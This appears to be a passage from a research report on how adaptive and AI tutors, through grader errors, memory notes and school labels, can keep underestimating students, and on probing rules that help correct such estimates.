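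Now suppose the grader regularly rejects one in twenty of Jane's right answers. In 100 tasks at the intended difficulty, she gets 75 right, but the tutor records only 71. The tutor lowers its estimate and gives her easier tasks, until she is getting 79 in 100 right. The grader rejects four of those, so the tutor records 75, which matches its prediction. The estimate then stays too low, because the rejections cancel out the four extra right answers that should have raised it.

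At this rate a marking error occurs about every 25 answers, before the estimate has recovered from the last one. Jane's record now looks like that of a less able student whose answers were all marked accurately. Anyone who compared the tutor's predictions with its recorded marks would find that they matched.

A tutor that uses a mastery threshold recovers more easily from a wrong estimate. Under Bayesian knowledge tracing with the parameters used earlier, a student who answers everything correctly would pass at the third problem. If the grader wrongly rejects the third answer, the estimate drops from 0.945 to 0.72 and the student passes at the fifth. Further grading errors would add more problems, but a run of right answers would still end the exercise. The loop is hardest to break in tutors that keep adjusting the difficulty to hold the success rate constant.

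### When tasks become too easy to teach anything

Kamalov and colleagues calculate how often a grader has to make this mistake before the student stops learning. Their simplified model assumes that a task teaches only if its difficulty is within a certain distance, *w*, of the student's ability. The critical error rate then follows in four steps:

1. The tutor adjusts the difficulty until the share of answers it records as right equals its target, *p*.
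2. The grader rejects a share *r* of the right answers, so the recorded share is (1 − *r*) times the true share. The student's true success rate must therefore be *p* / (1 − *r*).
3. On a task *w* units below their ability, students succeed with probability σ(*w*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*w*), the logistic formula used earlier. Tasks with a higher success rate than this are too easy to teach anything.
4. Learning therefore continues only while *p* / (1 − *r*) is below σ(*w*), and harm sets in when *r* exceeds 1 − *p* / σ(*w*).

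If the target is 75 per cent and the student learns only from tasks within 1.5 units of their ability, σ(1.5) is 0.818 and the critical error rate is 1 − 0.75 / 0.818, or about 0.083. With a 5 per cent error rate, the student's true success rate is 79 per cent and the tasks are 1.32 units below their ability instead of 1.10, which is about 0.22 units too easy, but the student still learns from them. With a 10 per cent error rate, the tasks are 1.61 units below, outside the range, and in the model the student slowly forgets without learning anything new.

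The result depends heavily on the width of the range, which Kamalov and colleagues assumed rather than measured in students. If tasks teach within 1.2 units, the critical error rate in this example falls to 2.4 per cent, and if they teach within 2 units, it rises to 15 per cent. The result also depends on the target success rate. With the range at 1.5 units, a tutor that aimed for 65 per cent success could tolerate an error rate of about 20 per cent, because its tasks start further from the easy edge of the range. The formula is therefore more useful for showing whether a design choice raises or lowers the critical error rate than for predicting when a particular product will fail.

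The model also leaves out wrong answers marked right, which push the estimate up. At 75 per cent success, a student gives three right answers for every wrong one, so accepting 15 per cent of wrong answers would cancel the effect of rejecting 5 per cent of right ones. In the pilot test, Mistral-7B's only errors were accepting 25 to 30 per cent of wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, students it graded would settle on tasks 0.4 to 0.5 units too hard. The balance of the two errors determines whether a tutor's estimate drifts down or up, and the same grader can have a different balance for different students.

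### Ten thousand simulated students

To see what the loop does over time, Kamalov and colleagues simulated 10,000 students who each worked through 100 tasks. Ability was scored from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5 at the start. The grader made no mistakes for four in five students. For the rest, it rejected 5 per cent of correct answers at random, which was the worst grader's rate for second-language English in the pilot test. Both groups had the same starting abilities and learned at the same speed. The tutor matched each task's difficulty to the student's estimated ability, aiming for half the answers to be correct. It did not check whether it was underestimating students.

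The correctly graded students finished with an average ability of 0.922 and the misgraded ones with 0.884, having learned about 9 per cent less. When Kamalov and colleagues raised the error rate to 15 per cent, the misgraded students finished at 0.774, and the gap was 0.147. They also repeated the experiment with a neural network in place of the simple updating rule:

| Right answers marked wrong | Gap in final ability, simple updating | Gap in final ability, neural network |
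|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.038 | −0.003 |
| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 |

The simulation used a narrow teaching range, for which the formula gives a critical error rate of 4 per cent. In the main runs, the benefit of a task tapers off with distance rather than stopping abruptly, which raises the critical rate to about 8 per cent. Above that rate, theory predicts that a student becomes trapped and declines in ability, but the simulated students only learned more slowly. Even with 30 per cent of their right answers marked wrong, their average ability rose from 0.5 to 0.616. Each extra percentage point of error added about 0.008 to the gap at low error rates and 0.012 between 10 and 15 per cent, so the harm grew somewhat faster as errors increased, but without a sudden jump.

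One likely reason is that each answer in the simulation moves the estimate by about 0.1, nearly the width of the teaching range, so some tasks are at a useful level by chance. A hundred tasks may also be too few to show the long-run decline.

The tutor greatly underestimated both groups of students. At the end, it estimated the misgraded students' average ability at 0.593, when the true average was 0.884, and the correctly graded students' at 0.682, when the true average was 0.922. Most of the underestimation therefore came from slow updating, as the estimates lagged behind students who were learning quickly. The grading errors added only about 0.05.

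### What makes the loop weaker or stronger

The tutor's starting estimates made little difference in this simulation. When Kamalov and colleagues set every starting estimate 0.2 too low, the gap between the groups at a 5 per cent error rate rose from 0.037 to 0.044. When they set every one 0.2 too high, the gap fell to 0.031. They explain that the starting estimate stops affecting the tutor's later estimates within a few tens of tasks.

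This test gave all students the same wrong starting estimate, so it does not directly show what happens when the tutor underestimates one student but judges the others correctly. Under the updating rule, though, an error in one student's starting estimate halves about every 20 answers, so an initial error of 0.2 falls below 0.01 after 100. The student learns less in the meantime, and 100 answers may take a few days or most of a term.

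Better estimation can prevent much of the harm. With the neural network, a deep knowledge tracing model, the misgraded students showed no loss of ability until the error rate reached about 15 per cent. Its tasks remained useful because they were close enough to each student's ability, but it underestimated the misgraded students relative to the others and set them easier work at every error rate.

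Kamalov and colleagues trained the network on students simulated by the same program that generated the test students, an advantage that a commercial product would lack. Another version, trained only on students of similar ability, hardly responded to answers and rated every student as roughly average. Because of this, misgrading could not lower its estimates, but correct answers could not raise the estimate of a student who was well above average either.

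Simpler changes to the tutor also helped. Doubling the size of each update cut the gap at 5 per cent error from 0.037 to 0.023, while halving the size raised the gap to 0.056. Using tasks that better distinguished stronger from weaker students reduced the gap to 0.013. Larger updates and these tasks both let the tutor follow the student's progress more quickly.

The main simulation's result depends most on the assumption that a task far from the student's level teaches almost nothing. When Kamalov and colleagues let students learn from such tasks at a quarter of the normal speed, the gap at 5 per cent error nearly vanished, falling to 0.008. The estimates were still much too low, at about 0.64 for students whose true ability was 0.97. In the Rajasthan trials of easier work, most students neither gained nor visibly lost from months of exercises below their grade, which suggests that real students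 are closer to this version than to one in which easy tasks teach nothing.

When a grader's average error rate is 5 per cent, the rate may be much higher for some students. When Kamalov and colleagues let the rate vary between students around that average, the worst-affected fifth had about 16 per cent of their right answers marked wrong and finished 0.137 behind. A developer who measured only the average would think the grader was close to harmless. The students at risk are those whose way of writing the grader repeatedly misreads, and there may be too few of them to affect the average much.

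### Practice that stops too soon

A tutor can also overestimate a student without noticing. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated students practising a single skill under Bayesian knowledge tracing. The students differed only in their chance of learning the skill at each problem, which was 5 per cent for slow learners and 30 per cent for fast learners. As is usual, the tutor used one set of parameters for every student. These were fitted to a mixture of both groups and put the chance of learning at about 10 per cent. The tutor stopped practice when its estimate of the probability that the student knew the skill passed 0.95.

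The tutor wrongly marked a skill as mastered for 5.5 per cent of the slow learners, compared with 0.3 per cent of the fast learners. Its parameters overstated how quickly slow learners pick up a skill, so a few lucky guesses were too easily counted as learning. The parameters understated this speed for fast learners, who did about five more problems than they needed, almost quadrupling their practice on average.

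When each group had its own correct parameters, the figures were 3.0 and 2.0 per cent. Under the shared parameters, the error rate for slow learners is only slightly above the 5 per cent that a threshold of 0.95 allows, and the average for both groups is well below it. The tutor would therefore pass a check of its overall performance. But a course contains many skills, and if the errors were independent, 43 per cent of slow learners would have at least one such gap after ten skills, compared with 3 per cent of fast learners.

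The simpler rule of three right answers in a row, which the Tennessee experiment also used, did worse, passing 10.3 per cent of slow learners and 0.9 per cent of fast ones too early. Requiring five in a row cut both figures below 0.5 per cent, but students who had learned the skill then did about ten unnecessary problems each, instead of four or five.

Separate parameters for each group do not help if the tutor's model of learning is wrong. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improved a little with every problem, while the tutor's model still assumed that a student either has a skill or lacks it. When the tutor declared mastery, slow learners had a 49 per cent chance of getting the next problem right and fast learners 60 per cent. Fitting the parameters to each group separately left the difference unchanged. The fitted model treated the mistakes of half-trained students as slips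 and put the slip probability above 40 per cent, so a wrong answer barely counted as evidence that a student still needed practice.

Some evidence from real students shows the same pattern. Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1994, observed that weaker students got less practice than they needed and did worse on the test than the model predicted. Doroudi and Brunskill add that this continued in later experiments, in which the tutor adjusted its parameters to each student. Khan Academy found that even after ten right answers in a row, students who had taken longer to reach that streak were more likely to get the next question wrong.

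When a tutor wrongly judges that a student has mastered a skill, it stops giving practice on that skill and gets no more answers that could correct the estimate. This is lock-in, but the judgement is not self-fulfilling, because declaring mastery does not teach the skill. If the next unit relies on the missing skill, the student will struggle there, and the tutor will lower its estimate for the new skill while still recording the old one as mastered.

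Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, propose that the tutor estimate how fast each student learns as they use it. It starts with several possible speeds, gives more weight to those that fit the student's answers, and carries the result over to the next skill. A slow learner would then get more practice on later skills without anyone labelling them as slow in advance. This version taught students more effectively and more equitably than the classic method. But if the tutor marked a student's right answers as wrong, it could still wrongly treat them as a slow learner.

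### The same mistake in a number, a placement and a note

Suppose Jane misreads the instructions on her first day and gets several easy questions wrong. How much this matters depends on where the tutor stores its judgement of her.

If the judgement is a number that the tutor updates after every answer, the error shrinks as Jane keeps working. How fast it shrinks depends on the size of each update, but as long as the tutor grades her later answers accurately, each one provides some evidence against the early estimate.

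A placement test uses the same kind of updating but stops after a fixed number of questions. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, studied able students who start a computer-adaptive test badly. The estimate of their ability drops at first and then climbs steadily until the test ends, which suggests that it would have climbed further with more questions. Early mistakes led to considerable underestimation even in tests of 45 questions, and many placement tests are shorter.

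Lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias in the other direction. The usual scoring formulas for multiple-choice tests allow for a weak student who guesses correctly but not for an able student who makes a careless slip, so a wrong answer to an easy question counts as strong evidence of low ability. Rulison and Loken found that a formula that allows for both helped the estimate recover faster. Without such a change, estimates for able students tend to be too low, which is the consistent direction of error that ERROR requires. After the test, only a retest can correct Jane's placement.

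The effect of a written note is harder to predict. DeepTutor, the system Zhao and colleagues describe, loads excerpts from its written profile of the student at the start of each session. A note about Jane's first day could therefore influence every later session, but DeepTutor also revises the profile after each session and could correct the note then.

Experiments on general-purpose assistants show that a note can start out more sweeping than the conversation behind it. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three language models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and asked them to write a note for later use. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model turned the temporary-sounding statement into a standing fact and left the other unchanged. The reverse never happened. Three memory systems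 already in use also made this change. Nobody has tested for this change in notes about students, but "is struggling with fractions" could become "struggles with fractions" in the same way.

The wording affected how one later model, GLM-5.2, behaved. It acted on the standing version without checking with the user 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the temporary version. Another model showed a smaller difference, and others showed none or the reverse, so there is stronger evidence that the wording is lost than that the loss affects what later models do.

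A false note can also last. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted plausible wrong facts in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. The errors carried through to the assistant's answers, where the altered records looked like valid evidence. Across all the kinds of error planted, 267 answers became wrong, and restoring the correct fact fixed 209 of them. The damage was worst when no other record contained the correct fact. This would often be true of a tutor's opinion of a student, because it may be the only record of that judgement.

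How long an error stays in a system's memory depends heavily on how the system stores its notes. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of a series of 15-turn conversations and followed it for 12 turns. At first, the planted error raised the chance of the same error in the assistant's reply by about 60 percentage points, but by the end it raised it by only 4 to 7. The error faded from memory when the system rewrote a single summary after every turn, but stayed there throughout when the system kept each exchange as a separate entry.

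The fading in the replies is less reassuring than it seems, because later turns were often about something else. When Xiao and colleagues asked directly about the false fact, the error kept appearing for longer. Loading a student's profile at every session is more like asking directly. However, nothing in these conversations contradicted the planted facts, whereas Jane can contradict a low estimate of her skill with fractions by solving some problems.

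A student can show that a tutor's low estimate of her is wrong only if the tutor sets problems that are hard enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an AI agent can draw a wrong rule from its experience, act on it, and then draw its next rule from the record of those actions. The next rule may contain the same mistake even if the first has been deleted, because the record remains. Similarly, a tutor with the note "needs simple explanations" would give simple explanations and ask simple questions. When it next summarised its sessions, it would find a student who did well with simple material and had never worked on anything else.

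Wang and colleagues tested agents on household, shopping and science tasks, and found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this account but do not prove it. They did not test tutors. In tutoring, the loop would also depend on how much a tutor's notes change its teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on language-model tutors, recommends directly evaluating whether tutors adapt to information about a learner, instead of assuming they do.

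### What lock-in requires

A wrong first estimate is therefore not enough to keep a tutor wrong about a student. Either the error must keep recurring, so that new evidence is as misleading as the old, or the tutor must not revisit its judgement. A conventional algebra tutor that checks each step by rule and updates a numerical estimate after every answer usually meets neither condition, so NO SELF-CORRECTION does not hold for it, except for skills it has stopped testing.

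A language-model tutor meets the first condition for students whose phrasing its grader regularly misreads. Those students cannot correct the error by working harder, because the same grader marks the extra work. A placement test with no retest meets the second condition for any able student who takes it on a bad day. A written profile can meet both conditions if the model that misreads a student's answers also writes the notes about that student, and later sessions never go beyond what the notes recommend. An occasional harder task, or probe, would help with an untested judgement. It would help less with a faulty grader, which may also reject a correct answer to the probe.

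## How long early labels last in schools

Even if a tutor never corrects its underestimate of a student, a teacher may notice that the work is too easy, or the student may do well in an examination that the tutor doesn't set or mark. PERSISTENCE, the last of the five premises, is that no such correction comes in time. Schools labelled children long before software did, and researchers have followed some of those children for decades.

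An early judgement of a student can persist in records, in other people's beliefs and in the student's self-image. Records include any file, class list or course placement that determines what the student does next. The beliefs that matter most are usually those of teachers and parents. Self-image is what the student thinks she is capable of. Correcting one of these may leave the others unchanged. A school can move a student to a higher class in a day, but she and her new teacher may still think of her as weak.

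### Comparing students on either side of a cut-off

Students with worse labels usually do worse later, but mainly because they knew less to begin with. To measure the label's own effect, researchers compare nearly identical students who received different labels, such as those who scored just above and just below a cut-off.

Suppose a test labels everyone with 60 points or more "proficient" and everyone else "needs improvement". A student with 59 points knows about as much as a student with 60, and one lucky guess could account for the difference. Researchers plot a later result, such as the share of students who enter college, against the test score. That share normally rises smoothly with the score. If it jumps between 59 and 60, one point's worth of knowledge can't explain the jump, so the label probably caused it. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

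The method works only if students cannot control which side of the cut-off they land on and nothing else changes at the cut-off. If everyone below 60 also goes into a remedial class, the jump reflects the combined effect of the class and the label. The result applies only to students near the cut-off. It also compares one label with another rather than with no label, so a jump could mean that the better label encouraged students or that the worse one discouraged them.

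### Test labels and college entry

In *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011) applied the method to the Massachusetts state mathematics tests in grades 8 and 10. Each student received a detailed score and one of four labels, from "Warning" or "Failing" up to "Advanced". They studied low-income students in city schools, at cut-offs where the label had no official consequences for the student. Colleges never saw the labels, so any effect had to come through the students or the people around them.

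Among tenth-graders on the border between "Proficient" and "Advanced", the higher label raised the share who entered college by 5.1 percentage points. This is a large effect, since fewer than 60 per cent of students near that border went to college. In grade 8, getting "Needs Improvement" instead of "Warning" raised college entry by 2.1 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. The other three comparisons showed no effect. With five comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the tenth-grade one about one time in nine, so these averages are only suggestive.

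The differences between students are more persuasive. Just before the test, students answered a survey about their plans. Among tenth-graders who did not plan to attend a four-year college, the "Advanced" label raised college entry from about 39 to 49 per cent. It made no detectable difference among those who did plan to go. Papay and colleagues expected this pattern, because a student who is unsure of her ability has more reason to change her mind when she gets new information. Teachers are unlikely to know which students have college plans, so at least part of the effect probably came from the students' own reactions.

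The effect of an eighth-grade label depended on the student's earlier scores. Near the bottom of the scale, the label affected only students who had previously scored above "Warning", which suggests that the fall discouraged them. Near the top, it affected students who had previously scored lower, which suggests that the rise encouraged them. *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (2016), the journal version of the study, again reports lasting effects on whether students went to college.

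These students also had their exact scores, which showed how close they were to the cut-off. If they had relied on the scores, the labels would have made no difference.

### Class rank and self-image

Children also judge themselves against their classmates, without any official label. In *Top of the Class*, Murphy and Weinhardt (2019) studied almost 2.3 million students in England who took national tests in English, mathematics and science at ages 11, 14 and 16. They asked whether a child's rank in her primary-school class affected her later results, independently of how much she knew at 11.

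Murphy and Weinhardt used the chance make-up of small classes, rather than a cut-off, to compare children who were equally far from their class average but had different ranks. Suppose two girls each score five points above their class average in mathematics. In one class, a few very weak children pull the average down, so most of the class is above it and the girl ranks tenth. In the other, a few very strong children pull it up, and the girl ranks third.

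Ranking one SD higher in primary school raised test scores by about 0.08 SD at both 14 and 16. Being top of the class in a subject rather than in the middle also raised the chance of choosing that subject for A-level, the exams before university, by almost 20 per cent. The effect on scores is about the size of the average expectancy effect in ordinary classrooms, but it lasts much longer. In North Carolina, a teacher's optimism no longer affected scores a year later. The comparison is uneven, though, because the English children had spent up to six years in the same class ranking.

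Neither the record nor teachers' beliefs can easily explain the result. Secondary-school teachers did not know how their students had ranked, and on average 87 per cent of a student's classmates were new. The effect was no smaller among students whose classmates were all new. Parents did not give higher-ranked children more time or money once the researchers allowed for test scores. An effect of 0.056 SD remained when the researchers compared each student's own results in different subjects, so a child's general competitiveness or a family's ambition cannot explain the whole effect.

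Primary school rank most plausibly has a lasting effect because it changes how good students think they are at a subject. In a survey of about 12,000 of the students, those who had ranked higher in a subject at primary school were more likely to say at 14 that they were good at it. Murphy and Weinhardt argue that this confidence makes effort easier. They acknowledge that the confidence could also come from better results, since nobody measured it at the end of primary school.

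*Class Rank and Long-Run Outcomes* (Denning, Murphy and Weinhardt, 2020) found a similar pattern in Texas. Among children with the same achievement, those with a higher rank in third grade were more likely to graduate from college and earned more 19 years later. A child can draw a mistaken conclusion from a low rank even though the rank is not a mistaken judgement by the school. These results suggest that the conclusion can persist long after she has left the teachers and classmates she had at the time.

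### A label that teachers read

American schools test the English of kindergartners who speak another language at home and classify those who score too low as English learners. Districts use different tests and thresholds, so two children with equal English skills can be classified differently. *English Learner Labeling* (Umansky and Dumont, 2021) matched such children using a national survey that gave them all the same English test. Teachers rated the classified children's academic skills lower than those of their unclassified matches.

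Kappan, an education magazine, summarised the working-paper results by grade. The difference was greatest in first and second grade, and it was not significant in kindergarten for language arts or mathematics. First- and second-grade teachers usually meet a child after the school has classified her, so one explanation is that the label shaped their first impression. Umansky and Dumont also consider an indirect route, in which classified children get less demanding teaching and really do fall behind, so later teachers judge them correctly. A gap that appears after a year could therefore reflect either a lasting false belief or EFFECT.

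In bilingual classes, the researchers found no evidence that the classification lowered teachers' ratings. They had expected these classes to differ from others, because teachers in bilingual programmes may treat a child's home language as an asset. A label's effect on teachers may therefore depend as much on what they take it to mean as on its wording.

The evidence on later achievement is divided. Education Week (2016) reports an earlier study by Umansky of children close to the threshold for classification as English learners. Those who were classified scored significantly lower in mathematics and English in grades 2 to 10 than nearly identical children who were not. Umansky and Dumont note that another study of kindergarten classification found benefits. Along with the label, classified children receive language teaching and sometimes separate classes, which districts provide in different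 ways. Classification can clearly have lasting effects, but they need not be harmful.

### German tracks and the second chance

Germany sorts children into three kinds of secondary school at about age ten, which makes it a severe test of whether schools correct early mistakes. The high track leads to university, and the medium and low tracks lead to apprenticeships. Typically, only about 2 per cent of students switch tracks before the end of ninth grade.

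Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice*, used the cut-off method with birthdays instead of test scores. Children born before 1 July typically start school a year earlier than those born on or after it, so children born in late June are among the youngest in their class and those born in early July are among the oldest. At ten, the older children still have an advantage. In data from two German states, children born in July were 5.2 percentage points more likely than those born in June to attend the high track at 14. Some children's track therefore depended on the chance of their birth date.

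Being born just before or just after the cut-off made no detectable difference to men's wages, unemployment or type of occupation in adulthood. The study compared men aged 30 and over who were born between 1961 and 1976, and allowed for time in work when comparing wages. The implied effect of a higher track on wages was between −2.5 and +0.9 per cent, depending on the calculation, with a margin of error of up to about 7 per cent in either direction. In a simple comparison, men and women who finish the high track earn 23 per cent more than those who finish the medium one, but the two groups also differ in ability.

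This happened even though high-track schools taught more advanced mathematics, had teachers who had trained for longer, and had students who scored about one SD higher than those in the medium track. Dustmann and colleagues attribute the result to what happened after the early placement. The 5.2-point gap in attending the high track shrank to 2.0 points for graduating from an ordinary high-track school. When they also counted specialised high-track schools, which admit students from the medium track, the gap disappeared.

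Several features of the system made this possible. Every student in the lower tracks had to decide what to do next at the end of ninth or tenth grade, so changing track did not depend on a teacher noticing a mistake. The specialised schools were designed for students who had missed the high-track curriculum, and many combined general education with a subject such as business or health. Universities had to count school marks mechanically, whichever kind of high-track school had awarded them. Public funding also kept the schools and universities fairly equal in quality. Students who joined the high track late could therefore reach the same universities, and the next institution judged them on recent work. Remedial students in American community colleges, by contrast, had less time left for the main course.

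The German result is only partly reassuring. It covers students on the border between two tracks, for whom either placement was reasonable, so a very able child in the lowest track may have had a harder time. Some of the convergence came from students who moved to a lower track. Students whose July birthday had helped them into the high track were more likely to finish it without going on to complete a degree. The correction took five or six years, during which the lower-track students had less demanding lessons.

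### A dropout warning that changed little

From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin ran a statewide Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, race and family income. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) explains that twice a year schools received a list that marked each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk.

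*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated almost a decade of these predictions. The labels sorted students well. About 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and just under 70 per cent of high-risk students, who were labelled red. A teacher who read red as "will drop out" would therefore usually have been wrong.

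The underlying scores were also consistently too low. For students with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating, the system predicted a chance of about 35 per cent if they were white and about 60 per cent if they were non-white. Low scores were supposed to bring help, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached white students before non-white students at equal risk.

Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of almost 12. The move from low to moderate risk had a smaller and equally uncertain effect. It is therefore unclear whether the warnings helped anyone, but the high-risk label is unlikely to have done much harm to students near the cut-off, so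 for them the prediction was not self-fulfilling to any large degree.

One likely reason is that schools did little in response to the predictions, and many may not have intervened at all. Staff in about two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year. The state advised schools to start with high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act and did not systematically collect data on what they did.

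Many students also seem not to have known about the labels. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black graduates of Wisconsin schools say they and other students were surprised to learn that the system existed. They consider the words "high risk" demotivating for students who are already struggling. Their testimony describes how a label might feel and doesn't measure its effect, but it fits the Massachusetts results. If most students never saw their colour, the Wisconsin study provides little evidence about what would happen if they did.

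Wisconsin may not have needed individual labels. Perdomo and colleagues built one model with all the available information and another with only facts about the school and district, such as size, funding and average scores. Of the 11 per cent of students rated most at risk by each model, 61 per cent graduated on time under the full model and 68 per cent under the school-level one. Both groups clearly needed help, and they argue that helping either would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount. A school-level warning can direct money to a school without labelling any child. However, it misses struggling students in successful schools, and it works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so segregated by income and race.

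### Where an AI tutor's label goes

An estimate that stays inside an AI tutor persists only through the tutor's record. If the tutor keeps that record from year to year, the German system suggests three ways to prevent the estimate from becoming permanent: scheduling dates for a fresh placement, providing a route into the harder course for students who missed the preparation, and basing later decisions on recent work. Without such a route, a corrected estimate may come too late to help, because the student has not covered the material that the harder course assumes.

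A dashboard can also influence what the teacher believes about a student. Its influence is probably greater if the teacher sees it before getting to know the student, because, as in the expectancy experiments, a false belief is easier to plant then. A teacher who first sees "at risk" beside Jane's name in March can compare it with six months of her work, but next year's teacher will see it in September, before she has done any work in that class. The English-learner study suggests that such a label may affect a teacher's judgement of what a child can do, although the resulting loss in achievement may be small.

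A dashboard that turns a continuous estimate into red, yellow and green can make two nearly identical students look different. Massachusetts students reacted to a label even when they could see their exact score, and a teacher scanning 30 names has more reason to rely on the colour. Showing the estimate with its margin of error and the date of the latest evidence would at least let the teacher see which labels are doubtful. The Wisconsin results also indicate that a warning is of little use unless the teacher knows what to do about it.

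Passing a label on also creates a copy that can go out of date. The tutor's live dashboard changes as the student answers questions, but an end-of-year report stays as it was when someone exported it, even if the tutor later raises its estimate.

Of the ways an early label can persist, the student's self-image is the hardest to control, because even if a school hides the dashboard, students can still see who is in which group and compare levels with their friends. The class-rank studies suggest that such comparisons can affect results for years, even if nobody announces a rank, and that a new teacher and a clean record may not be enough to undo the damage. If a tutor has shown a student a level that later proves too low, telling her so and showing her the answers that proved it may help, but none of these studies tested this.

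## Choosing tasks so that wrong estimates are found

An underestimated student can show that the tutor's estimate is wrong if the tutor sets a probe, which is a task above that estimate. Suppose a tutor that aims for 75 per cent success has the same estimate for two students, and the estimate is correct for one and one unit too low for the other. On ordinary tasks they get 75 and 89 per cent right, a difference of 14 points. On tasks half a unit above the estimate they would get 38 and 62 per cent right, a difference of 24 points. The tutor can tell the two students apart sooner with the harder tasks, but the student whose estimate was correct fails most of them.

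### A rule for when to probe

Too many probes would discourage students, so a tutor needs a rule for when to set one. Kamalov and colleagues added such a rule, the temporal fairness stabilizer, to the tutor in their simulation. On the simulation's ability scale from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Before each task, the tutor compares the student's estimate with those of all the other students. If it is more than 0.10 below the 60th percentile, a level slightly above the middle of the group, the tutor adds one to a counter. Otherwise it resets the counter to zero.
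2. When the counter reaches five, the tutor replaces the usual task with one that is 0.10 above the student's estimate, and the count starts again.
3. If the student passes, the tutor raises the estimate to at least the difficulty of that task.
4. If the student fails, the tutor returns to ordinary tasks until the counter next reaches five.

Suppose Jane's estimate stays near 0.45 while the 60th percentile is 0.65. After five tasks, the tutor sets her a probe, a task with a difficulty of 0.55. If she passes, her estimate rises to at least 0.55 at that step, but a grader that keeps rejecting her right answers may undo the gain before the next probe. If her true ability is 0.80, one probe cannot show it, so her estimate has to rise over several. Kamalov and colleagues kept the probes close to the estimate because most students would fail a much harder task, and the failure would reveal little.

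### What probes achieved in simulation

Kamalov and colleagues compared the stabilizer with three standard exploration methods, rules for sometimes departing from the usual choice in order to learn more. All the results below are for the 5 per cent error rate.

| Method | How the tutor departs from its usual choice | Final ability, misgraded students | Final ability, other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
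| No remedy | It does not | 0.884 | 0.922 | 0.038 |
| Random tasks | One task in ten has a random difficulty | 0.888 | about 0.92 | 0.035 |
| Optimistic estimates | It adds a bonus to the estimate, larger for skills the student has practised less | 0.901 | about 0.92 | 0.018 |
| Sampling from uncertainty | It draws a value at random from the plausible range and sets a task to match | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.019 |
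| Stabilizer | It probes students who stay below their peers | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.003 |

Random tasks barely helped, because the tutor returned to the same low estimate after each one. Optimistic estimates halved the gap because they led the tutor to set harder work.

Sampling narrowed the gap about as much as optimistic estimates did, but both groups finished lower than with no remedy. The plausible range depended on each student's recent marks, and the values drawn from it led to easier tasks for both groups. Misgraded students finished 0.048 lower and correctly graded students 0.066 lower, so the gap shrank only because the correctly graded students lost more. An auditor who looked only at the gap would rate the two methods about equal, although misgraded students finished 0.065 higher with optimistic estimates.

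The stabilizer raised misgraded students by 0.088. It also probed correctly graded students whose estimates lagged behind their peers', and the correctly graded group gained 0.053. That is more than half the gain of the misgraded students, which suggests that probes helped largely by speeding up a slow estimate. The tutor still underestimated misgraded students by 0.026 more than the others, down from 0.047. A school that used those estimates to form classes would still place some misgraded students too low, even though they had learned almost as much as the others.

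The neural network needed probes less because it already tracked students well. There was a gap to close only at high error rates, and when 30 per cent of right answers were rejected, the stabilizer removed it with only a few probes per student over 100 tasks. The optimistic method did harm here because it added a bonus to estimates that were already about right. This made the work too hard for everyone, and misgraded students finished at 0.736 instead of 0.981. A developer therefore needs to know how the tutor's estimates go wrong before choosing an exploration method.

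Kamalov and colleagues conclude that generic exploration cannot replace a rule aimed at students who stay behind. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because they ran each rival method at one standard setting, and only the stabilizer could compare students with their peers or retain a level a student had reached. The stabilizer's performance also depends on its settings. When the tutor waited for twelve tasks instead of five before each probe, the remaining gap was 0.025, larger than with optimistic estimates.

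Comparing students with their peers also fails if the grader misreads a whole class, such as one of recent immigrants, because nobody then stands out as low. Kamalov and colleagues tested a version for such cases that instead counts tasks below a fixed difficulty. It left a gap of 0.025 at a 5 per cent error rate. At 15 per cent, it left a gap of 0.098, compared with 0.024 for the usual version.

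### Failed probes and lucky guesses

About half of all probes failed (47 per cent at the 5 per cent error rate). To test how much harm this might do, Kamalov and colleagues made failed probes harmful. In the harshest version, students learned nothing for five tasks after each failed probe, and the tutor also cut its estimate of them by 0.10. Misgraded students then finished at 0.947 instead of 0.972, still well above the 0.884 they reached without probes. The gap was 0.008. With 15 per cent of right answers rejected, they finished at 0.912, compared with 0.774 without probes.

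These results favour probing, but the simulation understates the harm a failed probe can do. Its tutor aimed for 50 per cent success, so failure was not unusual. Students used to 75 per cent success would notice the change. The simulated students also never gave up, whereas a real student may close the program after failing a task. Kamalov and colleagues tested the stabilizer only on simulated students, and they say that real students' tolerance of probes still needs checking. They recommend that a failed probe should never lower the estimate below its previous value, because otherwise probes meant to detect underestimation would also cause it. A tutor could also introduce a probe as a challenge that doesn't count against the student.

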